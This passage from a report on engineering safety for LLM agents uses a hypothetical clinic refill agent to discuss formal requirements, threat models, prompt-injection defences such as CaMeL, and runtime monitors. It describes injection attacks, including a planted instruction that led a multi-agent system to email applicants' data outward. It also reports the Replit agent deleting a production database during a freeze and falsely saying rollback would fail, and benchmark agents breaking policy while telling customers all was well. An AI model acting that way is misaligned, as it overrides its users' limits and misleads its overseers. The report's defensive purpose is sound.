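In words, either the agent does not submit m until the check has come back clear, or it never submits m at all. Without the part after "or", a run in which the agent passed the case straight to a clinician would break the rule, because "until" requires the check to happen eventually.

Temporal logic traditionally describes systems that run forever. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, applies it to finite runs because an agent's plan ends, so "at every step" means up to the last step of the run. If the agent reads the record, gets a clear check and then submits, the run satisfies the formula. If it submits before checking, the run fails at the moment of submission.

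The formula is stricter than the English wording of R2, which requires only a check. An agent could satisfy that wording by running a check, receiving a warning about a severe interaction, and submitting anyway. Whoever writes the formula has to decide whether the result must also be clear, and this formula requires that. Some makers would want a stricter formula, because this one lets a single clear check cover every later submission of the same medicine in that run.

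A formula can easily look right and be wrong. For example, G(submit(m) → F clear(m)), where → means "if ... then" and F means "now or at some later step", accepts a run that submits first and checks afterwards, and rejects one that checks, submits and stops. It looks right because it reads naturally as "whenever the agent submits, there is a clear check".

Formal rules are useful because software can search for ways to break them. Doshi and colleagues gave their calendar agent two such rules. One keeps private event details away from people not invited to the event, and the other requires an email to every attendee directly after each change. They then built a small model of the agent in Alloy, a tool that examines every possible run up to a fixed length. Alloy quickly found a run that leaked private data by email when the rules were absent, and found none when they were enforced. This result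 comes from a simplified model with a few tools, not from a test of a working agent.

In the maker's traceability table, the row for R2 might read:

| Hazard | Unsafe control action | Requirement | Design | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1: harmful renewal at a pharmacy | Agent submits before checking allergies and interactions | R2, with its formula | Submission tool refuses a renewal without a clear check | T2: patient allergic to the requested drug; checker times out in half the runs | No violation in 200 runs of configuration 7 |

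### Can language models write the formulas?

Few people in a clinic can read temporal logic, so a maker might ask a language model to translate its requirements into formulas. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck in making agents safe, and cite a benchmark on which models translated only 24.8% to 34.2% of descriptions correctly. They warn of false assurance, because a checker using a wrong formula can report no violations in an unsafe run.

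Those percentages come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tested models on planning puzzles, not safety requirements. The models had to translate English into PDDL, a language that describes a starting situation and a goal so that a planning program can find the actions that lead from one to the other. The dataset has 145,918 pairs of English and PDDL from three toy worlds, in which robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms or paint floor tiles. Some descriptions give the position of every block, and others just ask the robot to turn each tower upside down.

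The researchers marked each translation by converting it and its reference solution into graphs of objects and facts, adding the facts that the goal implied, and checking whether the two graphs matched apart from the objects' names. They compared graphs because many different texts can describe the same puzzle. A planner could solve 94.4% of GPT-4o's translations, but only 24.8% of the translations described the right puzzle. The 34.2% is the score of Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model that the researchers had trained on the task. Many of the errors had little to do with meaning. Models kept adding object types that these worlds did not use, and scores rose considerably when the researchers ignored that mistake.

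Newer models have surpassed these figures, so 24.8% is no longer the state of the art. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested models on about 60 *Planetarium* puzzles in each condition, with up to two rounds of automatic correction. GPT-5.5 got 93% right without a worked example and 98% with one, and Claude Opus 4.7 got all of them right in both conditions. The sample is small, and the puzzles use the same toy worlds.

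*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* is closer to the refill agent's problem. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models translate 15 requirements from real software documents five times each, and judged all 450 formulas by hand. GPT 5.2 did best, with 83% correct on a single try, and GPT 5-mini did worst, with 63%. Only two formulas had faulty syntax. The most common error was leaving out part of the requirement, which happened in 32 cases, and 23 formulas could be true even when a system broke the rule.

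The models got one requirement wrong 83% of the time. It allowed manual override except under two named conditions. A typical answer was "if neither condition holds, override is permitted", which doesn't forbid override when one of the conditions does hold. The same mistake in R2 would give "if the check is clear, the agent may submit", which an agent that never checks would satisfy. Newcomb and Ochoa advise reviewers to check every "if ... then" especially carefully.

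Some requirements cannot be expressed in the available formal vocabulary. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) evaluated six models on 90 goals for testing video games, half of which the formal language could not express. The models were right 92% to 96% of the time, but each invented a formal goal for between two and four of the 45 impossible ones. A model could easily make the same error with R3 by writing a neat formula containing "danger_symptom", as if a program could read that off a message.

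A second model cannot yet reliably review the translations. When Rosa and colleagues inspected 24 translations by hand, their automated critic's verdicts matched theirs on only 13, and it accepted three translations that misstated the task. The critic in their main experiments was GPT-4.1-mini, so a stronger model might do better. The refill agent has only a few formulas, so its maker can have a human expert check them. The expert can also test each formula on a few runs that should pass and a few that should fail.

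### How far can a specification go?

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks that AI developers should write down far more of their requirements. In 2021 he wrote on Twitter that the wholesale rejection of other fields' safety practices was one of the dumbest mistakes smart people ever made. In 2022 he complained that almost nobody in AI alignment was saying "we just have to sit down and actually write a damn specification". He pictured hundreds of pages setting out specific behaviours and acceptable error rates for each area of application.

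Steven Byrnes replies in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* that this cannot work for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do the work of the most capable people. Colleagues at his former engineering firm built a sensor for a probe into the Sun's corona, and they knew exactly what it had to do: deliver a measurement at fixed intervals within stated limits of noise and drift. But if an AI were to found and run a company as Jeff Bezos did, its value would come from doing things nobody had thought of. In 1994, for example, nobody could have specified how to run a cloud computing business, because none existed.

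Byrnes calls the engineering practices the bare minimum for anything that has to work the first time in a new situation, but admits that nobody knows how to apply them to AGI. Byrnes expects that a specification would have to describe the AI's motives more than its actions.

A commenter who knows Leveson's methods answered that engineers needn't specify everything a system does and can instead specify the unwanted outcomes and the states in which those could occur. If lightning must never strike a device, "outdoors in a thunderstorm" is a state for the engineers to prevent. Byrnes's post had already argued against relying on a list of prohibitions, because a clever AI that follows the letter of the list will find loopholes, and for one that can follow the spirit, the single line "don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages.

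Even the refill agent could exploit a loophole if it could edit the medication list, because it could add a drug and then renew it without breaking R1. But this agent has only a few tools, and an analyst who goes through them will find the gap and make the list read-only. STPA depends on enumerating the control actions in this way. It is much weaker for an agent that can write and run any program, and Byrnes is right that a long list would not restrain an AI that invents new kinds of action. The second half of the argument matters less for a clinic, where testers and code can check behavior against detailed rules, however the model interprets their spirit.

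Another commenter proposed starting with narrow tasks and making those very reliable. Doshi and colleagues take the same view of agents, because the wide scope of a general-purpose agent makes precise safety requirements hard to state. Byrnes compared the commenter's proposal to engineering a car for a dry, warm indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour, which is better than nothing, but people will drive the car fast in cold rain. A system can be 99.99% reliable under test conditions and still fail when conditions change. As an example, Byrnes points to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules), which years of work had not eliminated.

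This objection also applies to narrow products, but it affects some requirements more than others. For R3, a miss rate measured on last year's messages may not hold when patients start taking a new drug with unfamiliar side effects, or when the clinic opens a branch where many people write in Portuguese. A program that compares drug codes for R1 is less affected, because it works the same way whatever the patient writes, provided that the record is correct.

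Unlike the maker of a company-running AI, the refill agent's maker can also restrict the intended use to conditions it has tested, such as adults who write in English about 40 common medicines. Ordinary code can then send everyone else to a clinician. That code can check an age or a drug name, but it can't recognise a side effect that nobody has described yet.

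## How does product security apply to an agent?

R4 forbids the refill agent from sending patient data outside the clinic, except to approved recipients. Some people may try to make the agent break this rule, so its maker needs a threat model as well as a hazard analysis.

### A threat model for R4

The maker first lists the assets, meaning whatever an attacker might want. For R4, these are mainly the records and messages of every patient at the clinic. They also include the credentials the agent uses to open records, because a thief could use them to open records without the agent, and the logs, which hold copies of what the agent has read.

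The agent has more entry points than its message box. Anyone with a patient account or a stolen patient password can send it messages. Text from outsiders also arrives through the record, for example in a hospital's discharge letter or a document a patient has uploaded. The model also reads replies from the interaction checker and the pharmacy's system. The tool descriptions and the agent's memory are entry points for anyone who can edit them.

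A trust boundary is a place where data passes from a less trusted source to a part of the product with more power. Ordinary programs check data there. For example, a date-of-birth field accepts only dates. A patient's message can contain any text, so it can't be checked that way. The maker should assume that hostile text will reach the model and put a second boundary between the model and its tools. At that boundary, the product should trust the model's requests no more than the least trustworthy text the model has received.

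The last part of the threat model is the authority that each tool grants.

| Tool | Authority the task requires | What an attacker could do with more |
|---|---|---|
| Record lookup | Read the record of the patient who wrote | Read any patient's record |
| Interaction checker | Send drug codes and allergies, without a name, to one approved service | Send any text to any website |
| Renewal | Send a listed medicine at its current dose to the patient's usual pharmacy | Send data to a recipient of the attacker's choice |
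| Escalation | Add a case to the clinicians' queue | Email a case to any address |

The agent can leak another patient's data only if it reads an attacker's text, has access to that data and has a way to send it out. The maker can't prevent the first, because reading messages is the agent's job, but can restrict the other two.

Published lists of attacks can help the maker find entry points it has missed. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK recommend two collections, MITRE ATLAS and the work of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. They warn that ATLAS and OWASP's list for language models focus on model weaknesses and may miss attacks specific to agents. Their reading list includes the newer *OWASP Top 10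 for Agentic Applications for 2026*. The agencies also recommend STPA and its security extension, STPA-Sec. The maker can reuse its STPA table of unsafe control actions by asking how an attacker might cause each one.

### Why prompt injection differs from SQL injection

Websites have faced a similar problem for nearly 30 years. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. If a program pastes a visitor's text directly into an SQL command, the visitor can include SQL that the database will run. To prevent this, programmers use parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder and the visitor's text separately. The database then treats the text as a value, whatever it contains.

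Language models have no equivalent of the gap. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that a model does not distinguish instructions from data. The maker's instructions, the patient's message and the record all reach the model as one series of tokens, from which it predicts the next token. If a message contains a sentence that looks like an order from the clinic, the model may follow it. David C thinks developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

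Some defences can make attacks harder. Training can teach a model to prioritise the maker's instructions, filters can remove suspicious sentences before the model reads them, and markers can show the model which text is untrusted. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) points out that such defences generally depend on what a model has learned and give no firm guarantee. Filters that look for known phrases are especially weak because an attacker can reword the attack.

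David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", an older term for a program that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. For example, a patient who can't open another patient's record might trick the refill agent into opening it. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises designers to limit the damage instead, and to consider not using a model if the remaining risk is too high.

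ASD's ACSC and its partners are stricter: they say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition of the same guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026, modified in September), repeats this advice. The refill agent reads health records and can seriously harm a patient, so its task is sensitive and not low-risk. The agencies also suggest asking whether an organisation could reduce or drop the task. For example, a clinic could issue a year of automatic repeats to patients whose treatment is stable, so nobody would have to read those requests. A maker that still wants to sell the refill agent would have to explain in its assurance case why the agencies' advice shouldn't apply.

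### Least privilege, identity and sandboxing

David C passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, when the refill agent opens a message from Maria Santos, the clinic's system would let it read only her record. Even if her message took complete control of the agent, the agent couldn't reveal anyone else's data.

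The clinic can't apply the rule in full. The agent needs authority to send a renewal to a pharmacy, which Maria doesn't have, so code outside the model has to check each submission. The record may also contain a letter from an outsider who has no right to Maria's data. Limiting the agent to one record doesn't protect her from that outsider, so the maker also has to restrict where the agent can send data.

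These limits are fairly easy to set for an agent with four tools, but much harder for a general office assistant. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public, as an open question, how to establish least privilege for an agent when its necessary actions are not fully predictable. The draft drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

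The timing of permission checks also matters. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a hypothetical customer support agent whose owner checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker takes over a third-party scheduling component. The agent still relies on the old approvals, so the attacker can use its account functions and then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions at each call would have stopped the attacker from using the account functions.

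Agents also need their own identities. In NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*, Fisher and Galluzzo report that people commonly share their own passwords with agents. If the refill agent logs in as Dr Lee, it can see everything Dr Lee can, and the log won't show which of them opened a record. Many developers instead give an agent a permanent key to a service. Anyone who obtains the key can use it, and developers often leave keys unprotected in settings files and logs.

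A safer credential would open only Maria's record and expire after ten minutes. The clinic's system could issue one at the start of each run. Fisher and Galluzzo note that standards for granting access, such as OAuth 2.0, already support narrow, short-lived credentials. NIST is still working out how to adapt these standards to agents. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October.

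The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes tying each agent's identity to verifiable facts, such as a digital signature of its current code and model, and checking them at every critical operation. Each log entry would then identify the software that acted, and the clinic could block an altered agent. A maker that rents its model would need the supplier to confirm the model's version.

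Identity checks don't detect prompt injection, because an agent that follows an attacker's instruction is still running the right code with valid credentials.

A sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses software can reach. The refill agent never needs to run code it has written, so its sandbox can forbid this. It can also block every network address except those of the model's supplier, the record system, the interaction checker and the pharmacies. ASD's ACSC and its partners add that agents should have no write access to logs, since an attacker could otherwise use the agent to erase the evidence. Approved connections can still carry the wrong data. For example, if the renewal form has a free-text note to the pharmacist, the agent could put a patient's whole history in it. The maker can remove the note or replace it with a few fixed phrases.

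Approvals are more useful if the clinic keeps them for the few actions that need a clinician's judgment. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that people who receive too many approval requests start to approve them without reading. This could happen if the clinic skipped some of the work described above and had a clinician approve each access to a record instead.

### How CaMeL keeps untrusted text from choosing actions

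The defences above limit what an agent can do after an attacker has misled it. Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, published a design in 2025 called CaMeL, which tries to keep untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions at all. It develops an idea of Willison's, the Dual LLM pattern, which divides the work between two models. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe how it works:

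1. A planning model reads the trusted request and the descriptions of the tools. It sees no outside text.
2. It writes a Python program that sets out which tools to call and under what conditions.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It stores whatever the tools return in variables, and the planning model never sees their contents.
4. When the program needs to extract or summarise something from untrusted text, a second model does this. This "quarantined" model can't call the privileged tools.
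5. The software tracks where each value came from and checks it against security policies before each tool call. For example, a policy can forbid an email that contains private data if the recipient has no right to read it.

CaMeL treats its user as trusted, but the refill agent's users are patients, any of whom might be an attacker. The maker's standing instruction would therefore have to be the trusted request, and the patient's message would be treated as untrusted data. The program would ask the quarantined model which medicine the patient wants and whether she reports a danger symptom. It would then look up the record, run the interaction check, and submit or escalate. If the message contained an order to send records elsewhere, it might mislead the quarantined model, but the model could only return an answer that matches no medicine on the list.

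Since every request needs the same program, the maker could write it once by hand and leave out the planning model. The product would then hardly be an agent, but it may still meet a clinic's needs.

An attacker can still influence which branch of the program runs. For example, a message could mislead the quarantined model into answering "no danger symptoms", and the program would then submit the renewal. CaMeL therefore does more for R4 than for R3.

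Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks. It contains 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases, according to *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025). The test environment hides an attacker's instructions in material the agent may read, such as an email. *PromptArmor* (2025) counts an attack as successful only if the agent carries out every step the attacker wanted, so an agent that sent a patient's record to a stranger but missed a later step would count as having resisted.

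Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL was far more secure on AgentDojo than defences that mark untrusted text or repeat the user's task, with a comparatively small drop in completed tasks. The drop occurs because the planning model has to write the program without seeing the data. It can plan for "email this summary to Julie", but not for a request to do whatever a document says, because the steps depend on the document's contents.

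How much this matters depends on the model. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and another defence, DRIFT, with several models on three groups of AgentDojo tasks. With either defence, attacks mostly succeeded less than 2% of the time, and agents completed between about a quarter and two-thirds of the tasks when not under attack. Without a defence, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63.2% of the tasks, and the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded 50.4% of the time.

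CaMeL did worse against a different kind of attack, described in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026). The attacker's text imitates the structure of genuine data, so the quarantined model extracts a wrong value.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| CaMeL without security policies | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with security policies | 23.1% |
| CaMeL in strict mode | 0% |

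Strict mode also tracks what a program's choices reveal. For example, if a program sends an outsider the word "yes" only when a record lists a certain drug, a "yes" reveals that the drug is listed, even though the program never copies the record. The zero depends on having the right policies, and according to the paper, complete policies are much harder to write for real products. In the refill agent, a false value might be the name of the wrong medicine. The comparison for R1 would catch a medicine that isn't on the patient's list, but it would miss a swap between two medicines that are.

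CaMeL's guarantee also fails when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by its own copy of CaMeL without security policies. They planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague. The first agent fetched the data and the second had it summarised, both without changing their plans. But the second agent included the summary in its written request to the third. The third agent's planning model treated the whole request as trusted, so the agent followed the planted instruction in the summary and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

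The researchers prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more such agents has this weakness if even one tool returns untrusted data. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values between agents through separate channels, so the receiving agent's planning model gets only the instructions. Agents complete fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, but the drop is smaller with stronger models. The refill agent would have this weakness if its maker used one agent to read messages and another to submit renewals.

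### Why a low attack rate is weak evidence

Peters-Gill and colleagues also extended AgentDojo to groups of agents and tested five models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own copy, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. By studying how the agents passed text to one another, the same researchers had built an attack that got past the separate copies, so a buyer who saw only the 0.2% might wrongly conclude that separate copies were good enough.

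An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An attacker has an even chance of succeeding after five attempts if p is 12.9%, and after about 350 if p is 0.2%. The lower rate is a large improvement, but a simple script can send 350 messages in an afternoon.

The average may also hide an attack that works every time. A defence that fails in one of AgentDojo's 629 security cases has an attack success rate of 0.16%. If that attack is reliable, whoever finds it can use it at every clinic that runs the agent.

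Studies from 2025 and 2026 have generally found that defences that stop a fixed set of attacks do worse against attackers who adapt to them. Benchmarks also have flaws. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that some AgentDojo attacks overwrite information the agent needs, such as the details of a bill it has to pay. The agent then can't complete the task even if it resists the attack, so the benchmark can overstate how much a defence reduces the agent's ability to complete tasks. ASD's ACSC and its partners think gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.

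The maker can still learn from attack tests. It should first write down its design basis threat, for example someone with a patient account who knows the agent's prompts and has a month to experiment. It can then hire testers with the same knowledge and time, let them adapt to each defence, and report the most successful attack along with the average. For R4, however, a design argument is stronger than any of these results. If the credential for Maria's run opens only her record, the agent can't read another patient's record, however many times an attacker tries. This holds only if the record system enforces the limit correctly, which conventional tests can check.

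### Suppliers and the component inventory

Attackers may also reach an agent through its suppliers. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common format that programs called tool servers use to offer and describe their tools to the model. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that attackers can publish malicious tools under names similar to legitimate ones, and that some tools load new packages while they run. A tool's description is itself a risk, because models tend to pick tools with more persuasive descriptions. The agencies recommend a standard format for descriptions, without persuasive language, and an approved list of tools and versions.

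An ordinary software bill of materials lists code components. An agent's inventory has to cover everything that can change its behaviour.

| Component | What to record |
|---|---|
| Language model | Supplier, exact version, and any further training by the maker |
| Prompts | Full text, version, and who approved it |
| Tool servers and plug-ins | Publisher, version, permissions, and the text of every tool description |
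| Code libraries | Name and version, including libraries that other libraries load |
| Memory and reference documents | Source, date of the last change, and who can write to them |
| Filters and monitors | Version, rules, and any models they use |

The agencies refer buyers to CISA, the US cyber security agency, for the minimum contents of an ordinary software inventory. Their list of resources includes a G7 working group's paper on inventories for AI. The table above follows from the report's definition of a configuration, and a maker with good configuration management will already have most of the information in it.

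The inventory shows which products contain a faulty component and also helps the maker notice unannounced changes. If the maker stores a fingerprint (a short code computed from the text) of each approved tool description, its software can block a tool whose description has changed.

An inventory can't show what is inside a component. If an attacker had tampered with a model's training data, the version number would look the same. The maker can only treat the model like other software of unknown provenance.

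### Fixing and disclosing weaknesses

An engineer can usually fix a defect in code by correcting a faulty line. A test then confirms the correction, and the maker can tell customers which version is safe. A model's weakness to a particular attack can't be traced to a line of code, because it comes from billions of numbers that also produce the model's useful behaviour. The supplier can train the model on examples of the attack, but this only makes similar attacks less likely to work. A reworded attack may still succeed, and the training may change how the model behaves in other tasks.

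The maker can often fix a vulnerability by changing the software around the model. Suppose a researcher reports that a letter in a patient's record can make the agent copy the patient's medication list into the note to the pharmacist. Further training might reduce the attack's success rate from 1 in 20 to 1 in 500. Removing the note field prevents leaks through the note completely, and the maker can verify the change like any other code change.

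The vulnerability handling process for ordinary products needs some adjustment for agents. A maker that tries a reported attack only once may see it fail and wrongly dismiss the report. The maker should ask the finder for the attack's full text, the date or version, and the number of attempts and successes, then repeat the attack many times on the same configuration. It should also state at its public reporting address that it accepts reports of harmful behaviour, since a finder may not think of a misled model as a software flaw.

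Disclosure is also harder to time. For ordinary software, the finder and the maker can wait to publish a vulnerability until customers have the patch. A weakness in a rented model may affect hundreds of other products, and the model's supplier may never remove it completely. The maker therefore has to involve the supplier early and agree on a fixed publication date. Before that date, each affected maker can restrict its product's permissions. The public notice can then describe the weakness and the restrictions that contain it, but leave out the exact text of the attack.

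## What can be enforced by code outside the model?

Testing can't rule out that the refill agent's model will someday output a request for the wrong drug. But the model only produces text, so ordinary code has to send each renewal request to the pharmacy, and that code can check the request first. The maker can review and test the checking code like any other software.

### An old answer to a component nobody can verify

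Engineers have long surrounded components they can't verify with simpler ones they can. A boiler's safety valve, for example, opens at a set pressure whatever the burner's controls are doing. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes a software version called the Simplex architecture. A sophisticated controller runs the machine, while a small program measures how close the machine is to its safe limits and switches to a much simpler controller if it gets too close. Engineers need to verify only the small program and the simple controller to the highest standard. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose backup controller used the proven control laws of the older 747.

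In the refill agent, the model is the sophisticated controller, and passing a case to a clinician is the simple fallback. A runtime monitor decides between them. This is software outside the model that checks actions as they happen and can block them. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, argues that monitors suit language models because nobody can verify how a model reasons, but a monitor only needs to observe what a component does. The paper is a proposal without experiments.

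A monitor can enforce a limit only if someone can state the limit in terms that code can check. R1 (only listed medicines) and R2 (allergy and interaction check first) meet this condition, but R3 (missed danger symptoms) doesn't. Like any safeguard inside the product, a monitor doesn't lower the refill agent's class under IEC 62304, but the maker can fully verify the monitor.

### A rule in a prompt and a rule in code

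Replit sells an AI agent that writes and runs software. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who was building an app with it, declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission. The agent then deleted the app's production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,100 companies. It also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he tried one and recovered the data.

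The freeze was only a text instruction to the model, and the agent still had permission to delete the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, soon announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. If the agent can reach only a development database, the same command deletes only test data.

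Similar failures occur in benchmarks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers. The agent has the airline's policy in its prompt, but the tools carry out any well-formed request, including ones that the policy forbids. For example, an agent could cancel a booking that didn't qualify for cancellation and tell the customer that there was no problem. With GPT-4o mini, 78% of failed runs left the database in a wrong state without any tool reporting an error. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) also found that putting policies in an agent's prompt does not reliably prevent violations. A separate model trained as a guard cut successful attacks by 40% to 44% compared with prompting alone.

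A rule in the prompt is still useful because it makes the agent less likely to attempt a forbidden action. Code determines what happens if the agent attempts one anyway.

### A monitor for R1 and R2

The refill agent's monitor runs whenever the model requests a submission.

| | R1: listed medicines only | R2: check before submission |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The model requests a submission | The checker replies, or the model requests a submission |
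| State | The patient's active list, read from the record at that moment | For each medicine, whether a check for this patient has come back clear |
| Check | Is the drug code on the list? | Is the medicine marked as clear? |
| Response | Refuse and give the reason; after a second refusal, pass the case to a clinician | Refuse and request the check; after a second refusal, pass the case to a clinician |

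To enforce the temporal-logic formula for R2, the monitor needs to store only one yes-or-no value for each medicine. The value starts at "no" and changes to "yes" when a check comes back clear, and the monitor lets a submission through only if the value is "yes". A cautious maker would also reset it to "no" if a later check returned a warning.

Suppose Maria Santos asks for her blood pressure tablets, and the model requests the submission straight away. The drug is on her list, so the request satisfies R1, but the monitor refuses it because no check has come back. The model reads the reason, runs the check and tries again, and the monitor sends the renewal. If the pharmacy's system then times out and the model submits again, R1 and R2 would both allow the duplicate. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by recording each approved action before it runs, so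 an agent can't repeat a single-use action while its outcome is unknown.

The monitor must get its facts from trusted sources. It takes the patient's identity from her login and the result of the check directly from the checker. If it relied on the model to report that the check was clear, a false report caused by an error or misleading input would satisfy R2.

The maker must also decide what happens when the monitor fails, for example because the record system is down. LeanGuard, the system by Sankar and colleagues, denies any action for which evidence is missing. In their experiment, Reddy and colleagues instead let the action through if a check crashed, to avoid blocking legitimate requests. For R1, refusing is safer provided the case then goes to a clinician, because a refusal that nobody follows up could leave a patient without a medicine she needs.

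These checks are simplest to put in the submission tool. Reddy and colleagues found that extra checks added little on retail tasks, where the tools already enforced their own rules.

A monitor can prevent a wrong action more easily than it can produce a right one. It can pass a case to a clinician if a run ends without a submission or an escalation. But if Maria mentions fainting and the model ignores it, the renewal still satisfies R1 and R2, so the monitor allows it. The monitor also can't correct an outdated medication list.

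### Writing the rules: AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a small language for such rules. A rule names an event that triggers it, one or more conditions to check, and the response if all of them are true. R1 might look like this:

```
rule @unlisted_medicine
trigger SubmitRenewal
check !is_on_active_list
enforce invoke_action(pass_to_clinician)
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". A programmer writes the condition `is_on_active_list` as an ordinary function, so the rule is only as accurate as that function. AgentSpec's four possible responses are stopping the run, asking a person, carrying out a fixed action, and having the model reconsider. Only stopping the run and carrying out a fixed action can guarantee an outcome without relying on a person's or model's judgment.

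Wang and colleagues tested the language in three settings. In the first, they gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions of 25 kinds. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. In another 58 cases, the agent's code did not contain the requested flaw, so the rules had nothing to find. Excluding those, the rules caught 91% of 364 cases. Most of the misses were code that leaks secrets through side effects such as timing, where the rules caught 3 of 25 cases. People then inspected the flagged code and let 58 programs run because they were harmless.

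In the second setting, a simulated household robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task, such as pouring water on a laptop, but completion of safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. In the third, self-driving software complied with the law in every tested scenario that had previously led to violations.

The researchers wrote these rules by hand from descriptions of the same risks they then tested, so the results show that the language can express the rules but reveal little about risks nobody thought of. Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote after seeing a few examples give a better indication. On new cases, these rules caught 87.26% of the risky code and 70.96% of the household hazards, and they prevented violations in 5 of 8 driving scenarios. o1 is now an old model, and a newer one would probably write better rules.

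Rules of this kind add little delay. Wang and colleagues report an overhead in milliseconds, while a language model typically takes seconds to choose its next action. Dantas and colleagues found no overhead figures for most of the monitoring systems they reviewed, and no studies that measured the total delay to a task.

### What blocking costs

A monitor that blocks every action is perfectly safe but useless, so a figure for prevented harm means little without the share of tasks the agent still completes. In their review, Dantas and colleagues cite two studies on this trade-off, but the original papers support somewhat different conclusions from the review's.

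The first is *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), the source of an often-cited 65.37% fall in unsafe behaviour. ProbGuard tries to predict danger. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. ProbGuard reduces each situation to a few facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. From 30 recorded runs of a task, it estimates how often the robot moves from one situation to another. It then calculates the probability that the current run will stay safe, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

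| Response | Threshold | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warn the model and let it continue | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop the run | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the run | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |

The fall from 40.63% to 14.07% is a relative reduction of 65.37%. The 80.4% that Dantas and colleagues report as the completion rate is the share of the original completions that remained, and the agent completed fewer than half its tasks. At the same threshold, warning the model preserved far more completed tasks than stopping the run, but left more than five times as many unsafe runs.

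The robot used GPT-4o mini in a simulation. The method's formal error bounds require at least 185 runs, but this test had only 30. The results also depend on the threshold, since in separate driving tests the monitor raised no false alarms at 0.3 but flagged 75% of safe runs at 0.5. The refill agent doesn't need such predictions for R1 and R2, because the monitor can check each submission just before it happens. Prediction is more useful when danger builds up until it is too late to act.

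The second study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), tested two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. A verifier checked each action against the policy before it ran, and rejected actions went back for revision. For one model on the retail tasks, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of forbidden actions. Yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and without a violation.

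Dantas and colleagues conclude that blocking unsafe actions does not produce safe completion, because agents look for other unsafe routes. The figures don't show that blocking made things worse:

| Model and tasks | Correct, no verifier | Correct and safe, no verifier | Correct, with verifier | Correct and safe, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
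| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

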